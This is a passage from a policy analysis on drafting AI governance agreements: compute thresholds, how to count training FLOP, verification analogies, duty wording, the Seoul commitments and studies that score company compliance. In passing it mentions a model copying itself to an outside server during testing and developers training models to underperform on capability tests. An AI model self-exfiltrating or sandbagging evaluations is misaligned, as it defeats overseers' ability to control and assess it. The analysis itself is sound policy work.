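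The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit statement. Washington gave no detailed reason, but Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation in his summit speech. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. That may not have been the whole reason, since Britain also wanted to stay close to Washington. But if we accept the British explanation, vague wording, which is supposed to attract signatures, helped put Britain off signing.

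Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, as did China and Russia. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements at its adoption, and the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 90 countries and two international organizations. They had little to object to, since a government can comply with the declaration by doing nothing. It "takes note" of six initiatives, most of which it calls voluntary, and does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". Apart from the later endorsements, it is hard to name anything that followed from the text itself, as opposed to the voluntary projects it mentions.

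The declaration with the fewest demands has by far the most signatories. Four cases can't show that weak wording was the reason, because the hosts also invited different countries and chose different subjects. But a drafter who wants a specific duty should probably expect fewer signatories.

### A rule for choosing, with numbers

A drafter can decide whether to define a term by comparing two expected losses. The expected loss from leaving the term vague is the chance of a later dispute multiplied by the harm it would do. The expected loss from insisting on a definition now is the chance that the other side abandons the talks multiplied by the value of the lost deal. The drafter should define the term when the first loss is larger.

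Suppose two governments are negotiating a duty to report AI incidents and have not defined "incident". The American delegation values the agreement at 100 units (all numbers here are invented). It estimates a 30 percent chance of a serious dispute over the word, which would lose it 40 units, so the expected loss from leaving the word undefined is 0.3 × 40 = 12 units. It also estimates a 10 percent chance that insisting on a definition would lose the deal, an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units. The delegation should insist on a definition because the expected loss is smaller.

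The margin is small. If the chance of a dispute is 20 percent instead of 30, the expected loss from vagueness is only 8 units and the advice reverses. The calculation also assumes that a definition removes the dispute entirely. If it only cuts the chance from 30 to 10 percent, it saves 0.2 × 40 = 8 units, less than the 10 lost by insisting on a definition.

A delegation must also consider all the terms it wants to define together. If it insists on five definitions and each has an independent 10 percent chance of ending the talks, the chance of losing the deal is about 41 percent. It would do better to rank the terms by how much harm a dispute over each would cause and focus on the top one or two.

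### Where the rule fails

The main weakness is that the estimates are guesses. Nobody has a record of enough AI disputes to tell a 20 percent chance from a 30 percent one, and Fischhendler's finding about sudden escalation suggests that people will underestimate how bad the worst cases would be. Incentives can also distort the numbers, because the delegation's members get credit for a signature this week, while other people will have to handle a dispute in three years.

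The other side may also know more and have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a government knows that its leading laboratory has frequent accidents during internal testing and doesn't want to report them. It is almost certain that there will be a dispute over what "incident" means, but it expects to benefit from leaving the word undefined. It will not share that prediction, and it may exaggerate how likely it is to leave the negotiations if pressed for a definition.

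A delegation can get some of this information by asking about a specific case: "If a model copies itself to an outside server during a test and your engineers delete the copy within an hour, would you report it?" A clear answer may settle the point or reveal a disagreement while there is still time to deal with it. The other side may refuse to answer for innocent reasons, such as a lack of instructions from its capital, but a refusal should usually raise the estimated chance of a dispute. In the example above, raising that chance from 30 to 50 percent would increase the expected loss due to vagueness from 12 to 20.

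### Which AI terms can stay open

For many terms, a drafter can decide without numbers by using the distinction Koremenos and Hong draw between missiles and child labor. A drafter can safely leave a term vague if each side would still want the agreement even if the other applied the reading it likes least, and if nobody has to act on the term before the parties can next discuss it.

The clauses in this table are invented.

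| Term and clause | The reading you like least | Can it stay open? |
|---|---|---|
| "Trustworthy AI", in a preamble | The other side calls all its own systems trustworthy. | Yes. No separate duty depends on the term. |
| "Best practices", in a promise to exchange testing methods | The other side sends only what it has already published. | Yes. You can send less next time. |
| "Severe risk", in a promise to study thresholds | The other side studies only biological weapons. | Yes. You still learn something. |
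| "Severe risk", in a promise to withhold dangerous models | The other side never finds a risk severe. | No. Your companies hold back products while their competitors sell theirs. |
| "Incident", in a promise to warn within 24 hours | The other side reports only accidents that have already killed people. | No. The warning comes too late, and so would any discussion of the word. |

"Severe risk" can be left vague in one clause but need a definition in another, so drafters have to decide clause by clause. This matters most when negotiators copy language from an earlier declaration. The Seoul ministers could leave the term open because they had promised only to work on it. A government that uses the same term in a promise to withhold models needs to define it first.

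## Defining the systems covered and setting thresholds

A government that promises to report accidents with "frontier models" has to know which models those are, but existing texts define the term differently. If one side's definition covers thirty models and the other's covers three, the first side will not receive most of the reports it expects.

Drafters can define the covered systems in four main ways. They can name the models, set a threshold for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model), measure what the models can do, or base the definition on the hardware or the developer's size. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, offers useful criteria for comparing these approaches. The state officials who review its definitions each year must consider how simple the definition is, how early a developer can tell whether the law applies to it,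 and whether outsiders can verify this (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Naming the models

The simplest way to define the covered systems is to list them, as in "Each side will report any theft of Model A, Model B or Model C." Both governments can apply a list on the first day, and outsiders can check it. But a list misses every model that comes out later, and a developer could try to escape it by giving an updated model a new name.

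A drafter can prevent that by defining what counts as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission applies the EU AI Act, treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the initial training on a huge amount of data. Whatever the developer does to the model afterwards counts as part of the same model, so renaming it or training it further does not create a new one. A new pre-training run does, so the parties still need a quick way to add new models to the list.

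The EU AI Act also supplements its compute threshold with a kind of list. Under *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model as posing "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, even if it falls below the threshold. This works because the Act gives one body the power to decide. Two rival governments would probably each want a veto over additions, which would let either keep its own newest model off the list.

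### Counting training compute

Most current texts base their thresholds on training compute, because developers plan it in advance and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold as California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposed much lower thresholds in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

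| Text | Threshold (FLOP) | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 | An international authority monitors the training. |
| MIRI draft | 10^23 of further training on an existing model | The training is forbidden. |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | The model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission presumes systemic risk, and the developer must notify it within two weeks. |
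| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | The model counts as a frontier model. |

The highest threshold is ten thousand times the lowest because the texts have different purposes. MIRI wants to stop dangerous training early, while California wants to avoid regulating smaller companies. A drafter who borrows a threshold should therefore check why it was set.

None of these compute figures appears to have changed in 2026, though reviewing the European one was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and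 EU governments. The EU amended the AI Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but mainly to address implementation problems such as missing technical standards. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments on the definitions until June 1, and the department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

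A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models cross the threshold, as Bertuzzi describes. Developers also learn to get the same capability from less compute. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes about 1.25 × 10^25 after four years, far below California's threshold.

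Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, in which they train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) points out that a student can rival its teacher while using far less compute. The Commission leaves the teacher's compute out of the student's total. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's law originally covered distilled models but the final version does not. In California, distillation leaves a larger gap when the student and teacher come from different companies. A large company that trains both must still assess the risks of using the teacher internally, because the teacher is itself a frontier model.

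The American and European rules also differ when one company builds on another's model. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Curl says SB 53 seems to count both, so the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the company would have trained a frontier model. The EU's main test is whether the new training exceeds a third of the original amount, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Here the new training is 22 percent of the original, so the company would normally not take on the duties of the model's provider. Companies often can't do this calculation. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, a family of models that many others build on.

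### One model, several totals

Two governments that agree on a threshold of 10^25 can still get different totals for the same model. Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of parameters ("experts") and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time. The laboratory trains it on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

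A common rule of thumb for training compute is six operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Counting active parameters gives:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting all parameters gives:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (30 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

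The second total is 20 times the first. The first puts the model below both the European and the Californian thresholds, and the second puts it above both.

The smaller figure is more accurate, because experts that don't receive a token do no computation for it. But an official could arrive at the larger one in good faith. The Commission's guidelines contain the same formula and define its first term as the "total number of model parameters". They provide it only for certain dense models, in which every parameter processes every token, and someone copying the formula into another agreement could easily omit that condition.

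Suppose the laboratory spends another 2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The total based on active parameters rises to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but still below California's. An agreement that used the European threshold but counted only pre-training would not cover the model.

Governments could also disagree about how to count reinforcement learning. If three quarters of that compute went into generating the model's attempts and a quarter into adjusting the model, a government that counts only the adjustments gets 9.5 × 10^24, just below the line again. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the compute for generating private training data, even data the developer later discards, so the attempts should probably count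 in Europe.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A laboratory that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still have made an acceptable estimate.

A drafter can remove each of these differences with a sentence.

| Difference | Wording that removes it |
|---|---|
| Active or total parameters | "Count only operations actually performed. A parameter that a token does not pass through adds nothing for that token." |
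| Later stages of training | "Count pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning." |
| Attempts and generated data | "Count the operations used to generate training data and reinforcement-learning attempts, including any that the developer discards." |
| Teacher models | "Do not count the training of a teacher model." |
| Numerical precision | "Count every operation equally, whatever its precision." |
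| Errors in the estimate | "If the developer's range of estimates includes the threshold, treat the model as above it." |

Under these rules, both governments get 1.1 × 10^25 for the example. The rules could instead count the teacher model's compute, which would close the distillation gap but require figures that the student's developer may not have. To avoid divergent readings, it matters more that the parties settle the question than which answer they pick. They should also attach a calculation like the one above, because an official who has misunderstood a rule will notice when the numbers don't match.

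### A limit without an agreed measurement

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, they promised not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both knew what a kiloton was, but neither could measure the other's explosions up close, so each had to estimate the yield from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometers away.

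The same explosion produces a stronger distant signal in some places than in others. The hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada absorbs much of the wave's energy, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lets more of it through. Seismologists have published formulas that relate the magnitude *m* of the waves to the yield *Y* in kilotons. Widely used versions for hard or water-saturated rock are:

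Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

If a station records a magnitude of 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.57, or a yield of 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ *Y* = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.07, or 117 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would see a flagrant violation where there was none.

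The negotiators had anticipated this, and a protocol to the treaty required each side to hand over geological data about its test sites and the yields of some past explosions, which the other side could use for calibration. But the exchange was due only after ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the limit.

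American analysts corrected for the difference in geology, but experts disagreed about the size of the correction. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Soviet Union accused the United States of exceeding the limit too. Many seismologists thought the American correction was too small, and in 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about 20 percent. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit.

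The two governments then tried measuring yields together in the Joint Verification Experiment. In the late summer of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. They lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on distant seismic stations. They then compared the results with seismic measurements of the same explosions.

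A new protocol, signed in June 1990, gave each side the right to take such measurements on the other's territory for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and to use seismic stations inside the other country. The treaty took effect that December, more than 16 years after it was signed and seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

Training compute is easier to measure than an explosion's yield for the laboratory doing the training, but not for a foreign government. The Commission's guidelines offer a second formula, which multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. Suppose a foreign government learns that a laboratory ran 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 25 days. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each, the chips could have performed at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations. If they achieved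 30 percent of their peak, the total is 6.4 × 10^24. At 50 percent it is 1.07 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. Only one side knows the achieved share well, as with the geology of Semipalatinsk, so the parties should agree to exchange it before they need it in a dispute.

### Measuring what a model can do

Most drafters care about capability, and compute is only a substitute for it. Under the EU AI Act, the underlying test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model has these capabilities, which a developer can try to rebut with evidence such as benchmark results.

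The Commission's threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model can fall below it without becoming any less dangerous. That may be reasonable for a regulator that wants to concentrate on the newest risks, but in an agreement between governments, the two sides would have to keep agreeing on which models are the most advanced, including unreleased ones.

The United States took a different approach in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created the category of "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures "advanced cyber capabilities" (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers can voluntarily give the government access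 to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished the details in August but had not published them by September.

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game, since developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. But a definition that depends on a secret test is useless in an agreement with a foreign government. If the United States promised China that it would report accidents with "covered frontier models", China couldn't tell whether a missing report was a breach or whether the model's secret test score had put it outside the definition.

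The American definition also appears to exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The Japanese trade site Cloud Watch (2026) reported that the review does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. This omission is strange if the aim is to find dangerous capabilities before release, because a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it.

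Capability tests have other weaknesses. A developer gets the result only after at least some of the training, so it can't use the test to find out in advance whether a duty will apply. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, since a model that fails a hacking task on its own may succeed with better tools or ten attempts. A developer who wants a low score can run a weak test or train the model to do badly. Once most models get nearly full marks, the test no longer separates frontier models from the rest.

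Drafters can deal with some of this by writing down the conditions of the test. An invented clause might read:

> This agreement covers a model if it completes at least six of the ten tasks in Test Set A, version 2. The tester will give the model the tools listed with the test set and five attempts at each task. The model completes a task if it succeeds in at least one attempt.

Two governments could each run this test on the same model and expect similar results. They would have to keep the tasks secret from developers but share them with each other, which may be hard when the tasks concern hacking or weapons. If they can't share them, they could test the model on harmless tasks that require similar skills, which would be less accurate but easier to agree on.

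### The control on "intrusion software"

Export-control officials have already tried to define dangerous software by what it does. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its 41 members agreed to control products related to "intrusion software". They wanted to stop companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team from selling spyware to repressive governments.

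The members' definition of intrusion software covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program would run instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

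Security researchers objected that this described much of their work. To prove that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. Exploits commonly change a program's execution path, whoever writes them. Because "technology" in export law includes technical information, a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might also have needed a license to explain it to the company. The rules exempted published information, but researchers usually report a flaw privately first so that the company can fix it before criminals learn about it.

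Wassenaar's members had agreed on every word of the definition, but an exporter could still face quite different rules depending on where it was based. The group's decisions are not legally binding, and each member writes them into its own law. The EU added the control to its common list in 2014, but national governments issued the licenses. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad license to export its spyware, then revoked it in 2016. The US Commerce Department proposed its own version in May 2015, under which it would normally refuse licenses for products that could use previously unknown flaws. It dropped the proposal after receiving hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Also in 2015, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty about the export rules.

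In December 2017 the members revised the control. It had referred broadly to operating and communicating with intrusion software, and they changed this to "command and control", which better describes what a spyware operator does. They also exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The definition of intrusion software stayed the same. The United States brought the revised control into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

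An AI agreement that covered "models capable of finding and exploiting software flaws" would run into the same difficulty, because defenders want such models too. Better technical wording would probably not separate attackers from defenders, since both need the same capability. Drafters can instead exempt particular activities, as the Wassenaar members eventually did. For example, they could exempt giving a model to a software company to repair its own products. It would help to show a draft definition to the people who build and use these systems before anyone signs.

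### Counting chips or revenue

The last method sets the threshold by hardware rather than by model. MIRI's draft covers any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which would fit in two ordinary servers. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and 40 years to reach 10^25. A limit this low suits an agreement meant to stop training, but in an agreement to report accidents with the most advanced models, it would cover a huge number of irrelevant computers.

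An advantage of limiting hardware is that inspectors can count chips. The obvious way to evade such a limit is to divide a large cluster into small ones. MIRI's draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together over a network. Each test needs its own definition. Two governments could disagree over whether buildings a kilometer apart are in the same place, much as Washington and Moscow disagreed about the "periphery" of a country in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Measuring capacity in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but not for algorithms that need fewer of them.

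Some laws set thresholds by company size, usually alongside compute. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but their transparency reports can be less detailed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

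New York changed its size test in 2026. The original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million training a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law uses California's revenue figure instead, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The change could matter for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sells little. A start-up that spends $200 million on training and earns $50 million would have been a large developer under the original test but is not one under the amended law.

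Revenue is easy to check for a company that publishes its accounts, but it has little to do with danger. Curl notes that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, could technically count as a frontier developer if it adapted the model for customer service. A government laboratory may have no revenue, so an agreement between the United States and China that used a revenue test could miss state research institutes unless it also set a budget threshold.

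### Combining the methods

Four invented cases show how differently the methods sort the same models. The list contains the three leading models on the day of signature.

| Case | On the list | Above 10^25 FLOP | Passes a hacking test | Developer earns over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company releases a stronger model a month later. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A start-up distills a leading model into a small one that hacks equally well. | No | No | Yes | No |
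| A travel company adapts a large open-weight model to answer customers. | No | Only if the original training counts | No | Yes |
| A state laboratory trains a large model for biology. | No | Yes | No | No |

For a duty to report accidents, most drafters would want to cover every case except the travel company's. No single column does that. Compute and capability together do, provided that the drafters adopt something like the European rule on modified models. A combined clause could read:

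> This agreement covers a model if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations or if it passes the agreed test. It does not matter who owns the developer or how much the developer earns. A company that modifies another developer's model has duties under this agreement only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute or enables the model to pass the test. The parties will review the threshold and the test every six months. The existing versions apply until the parties agree on new ones.

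The compute threshold gives developers early notice, and the test identifies small models that are unusually capable. Meeting either criterion brings a model under the agreement, so a developer can't avoid it by training more efficiently, and a very large model stays covered even if it does poorly on the test. As a result, the agreement will cover some large models that turn out to be harmless. That is tolerable when developers have to report accidents, but it would be much harder to accept if they had to delay a release.

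The last sentence of the clause guards against a gap in coverage if a review fails. It also favors whichever side prefers the old figures, since that side can keep them by refusing every change. The parties can limit this advantage by agreeing in advance on an adjustment, such as halving the compute threshold every 16 months if measured efficiency has doubled. They would then need to agree on how to measure efficiency, which is probably easier before either side knows which of its models the next adjustment would cover.

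## Wording the duty: verbs, triggers and exceptions

Once two parties have settled which models an agreement covers, they have to write down who must do what about those models, and when. A complete duty has seven parts. This invented clause contains all of them:

> Each developer shall publish a safety report on every covered model within seven days after first giving anyone outside the company access to the model. The developer shall answer every question in Annex A in the report, but may leave out details that would help someone build a weapon.

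| Part | In this clause | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "Each developer" | Everyone can wait for someone else to act. |
| Verb | "shall publish" | With a weaker verb, such as "aims to publish", trying is enough. |
| Object | "a safety report" | A press release would do. |
| Trigger | "first gives anyone outside the company access" | The developer can argue that the duty has not begun. |
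| Deadline | "within seven days" | A report two years later still complies. |
| Standard | "shall answer every question in Annex A" | A single page is enough. |
| Exception | "details that would help someone build a weapon" | The developer must publish something dangerous or break its promise. |

Drafters often leave out who must act by writing in the passive. If a commitment reads "Serious accidents will be reported," a government may assume that the company will report them while the company assumes that the government will. A missing exception is harder to notice. Most duties have a few cases in which compliance would be absurd or dangerous, and if the text doesn't cover them, each party supplies its own exception without telling the other.

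Some duties need fewer parts. A ban applies all the time, so it has no trigger or deadline.

### Shall, should and intend

On December 12, 2015, delegates at the Paris climate talks received what the French hosts meant to be the final text of a global agreement. Article 4.4 of that text stated that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where earlier drafts had used "should". American lawyers spotted the change, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, that the United States could not accept it.

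In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a legal duty, while "should" only recommends something. The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. The Obama administration planned to join the agreement without asking the Senate, where it had no hope of getting the two-thirds majority that treaties need. A new binding duty to cut emissions would have undermined its legal case for doing so. The French hosts treated "shall" as a mistake. A UN official read out the change to "should" in a list of minor corrections to the full meeting, and Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister chairing the talks, declared the agreement adopted.

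The Paris Agreement uses "shall" elsewhere, but often for procedural duties. Under Article 4.2, each country "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" climate targets that it "intends to achieve". A government violates this provision if it never submits a target, but not if it submits one and misses it. Drafters of AI commitments can easily make the same choice without noticing, because "shall adopt a policy on withholding dangerous models" looks much like "shall withhold dangerous models".

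Most AI commitments are non-binding, and their drafters usually avoid "shall" so that nobody mistakes the text for a treaty. They instead use "will", "should", "intend to" and "aim to", which have no settled order of strength. A drafter can avoid this ambiguity by using only two verbs and defining them in the text, for example "will" for conduct that the parties expect of each other and "should" for advice.

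### The Seoul company commitments

Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which is separate from the statement ministers issued there.

The clearest duty is to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France. It has an actor, a firm verb, an object and a deadline, so anyone can check whether companies met it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, checked in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then four more companies had joined, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of them had published a framework.

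The duties about what goes into a framework are looser. Companies will set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", but the passive verb leaves unclear who decides. Other sentences suggest that the company does. It should define its thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". As in the Bletchley Declaration, "as appropriate" leaves the choice to the signatory. One company could therefore set its limit at a model that helps kill a thousand people and another at a million, and both would comply.

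The text does require companies to explain their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. It also states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers wording that would pass this test: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. To use invented figures, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

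A risk threshold that limits the chance of an attack would be clear, but compliance would be very hard to measure, since nobody knows the present chance to within a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest basing decisions mostly on capability thresholds, which define what a model must not be able to do, and using risk thresholds mainly to help choose them.

The strongest promise in the Seoul text is that a company will not develop or deploy a model "at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. But the company's own assessment triggers this promise. The company may also change its approach as the science develops, as long as it explains the change publicly. A company whose new model is about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons, and still comply. Drafters could prevent this by adding that a new threshold applies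 only to models whose training begins after the company publishes it.

Companies must assess a model's risks before they deploy it, but the commitments do not define "deploy". They also set no deadline for "public transparency" about individual models. A company can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company again decides what is disproportionate. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its government, but only "as appropriate".

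### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

These gaps led to a public dispute in 2025. On March 25, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers could use it immediately, and anyone with a free account could use it within days. Google did not publish a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. A Google manager said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available.

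Google published a short model card on April 16, 22 days after the release, and a fuller report on April 28. The model became generally available on June 17. The card therefore came two months before deployment if "deploy" means general availability, but three weeks after it if "deploy" means giving the public access. Even on the second reading the card wasn't late, because the Seoul text set no date for publication. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports for all significant new "public releases". An experimental model that anyone can use is surely a public release, but that promise had no deadline either.

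In August, 60 members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, organized the letter. The signatories asked Google to define deployment in line with common sense, set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations, and disclose who tests its models and when. Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It told *Time* that it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the institute only after the March release.

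That timing did not clearly violate the Seoul text, under which companies consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". An earlier promise had a similar problem. Four developers agreed around the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the UK institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

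Three sentences would have settled the argument over the model card:

> A developer deploys a model when it first gives anyone outside the company access to the model, whatever the developer calls the release. Access for up to 500 invited testers does not count. The developer will publish the results of its safety tests no later than the day it deploys the model.

Under this wording, Google would have owed the results on March 25. California's SB 53, passed later that year, has similar wording. It requires developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and defines deploying as making the model available to a third party. But the law exempts access primarily for developing or evaluating the model, and a company could argue that an experimental release serves that purpose. A limit on the number of testers would make that argument much harder.

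Google might have refused to sign such a clause in 2024, because signing would have meant giving up the freedom to release a model before writing it up. A refusal would at least have revealed the disagreement early, as it would have with the Leap Day deal.

### What outside scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded companies on the eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 of them in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

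A zero means only that the scorers found too little public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Some barely develop models of their own, so they may have had few weights to protect.

On watermarking, the same situation raised the companies' scores. Those that make no audio or image models got full marks for labeling their output, which brought the average to 92 percent, compared with 84 percent among the eight companies that do make such models. The scorers had to improvise because the White House had asked very different companies to sign the same text.

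Two of the researchers scored every question separately before the team settled their differences. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. That figure overstates their consistency, because they would have agreed on about half the scores even if each had awarded points at random 53 percent of the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). The 117 disputed scores make up 24 percent of the total, so resolving them all in the companies' favor would have produced an average 24 percentage points higher than resolving them all against the companies.

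Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of these disagreements, along with differences in how much detail the companies published. The commitment to "protecting children" was among the hardest to judge. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Only Google and Inflection got credit for "empowering" their trust and safety teams. No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI, though a more lenient scorer might have accepted a free online course.

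Loose wording can't fully explain the companies' scores, however. OpenAI scored 70 points more than Apple, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, so they at least disclosed more than the others. Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, which may explain part of its low score.

A newer review, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), rates twelve of the frameworks that companies published after Seoul on 65 criteria. The median score is 18 percent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between the median and best practice is widest in risk governance, which includes who is responsible for decisions about risk. There the median is 20 percent, and a company matching best practice would score 75 percent.

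The companies could clearly do better, since some competitor already does. But the review measures the quality of a company's framework, while the Seoul text mostly required companies to have one, so a company can score 18 percent without breaking any promise it made. Together, the two studies are good evidence that companies disclose little and have thin plans, but rather weak evidence that they broke their commitments.

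Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it, which would help companies as well as critics. For example, a company could commit to "publish the number of staff on the trust and safety team and the releases they delayed" instead of "empower trust and safety teams". The specific wording is less inspiring, but two scorers would rarely disagree about whether the company had done it.

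### The White House Accord

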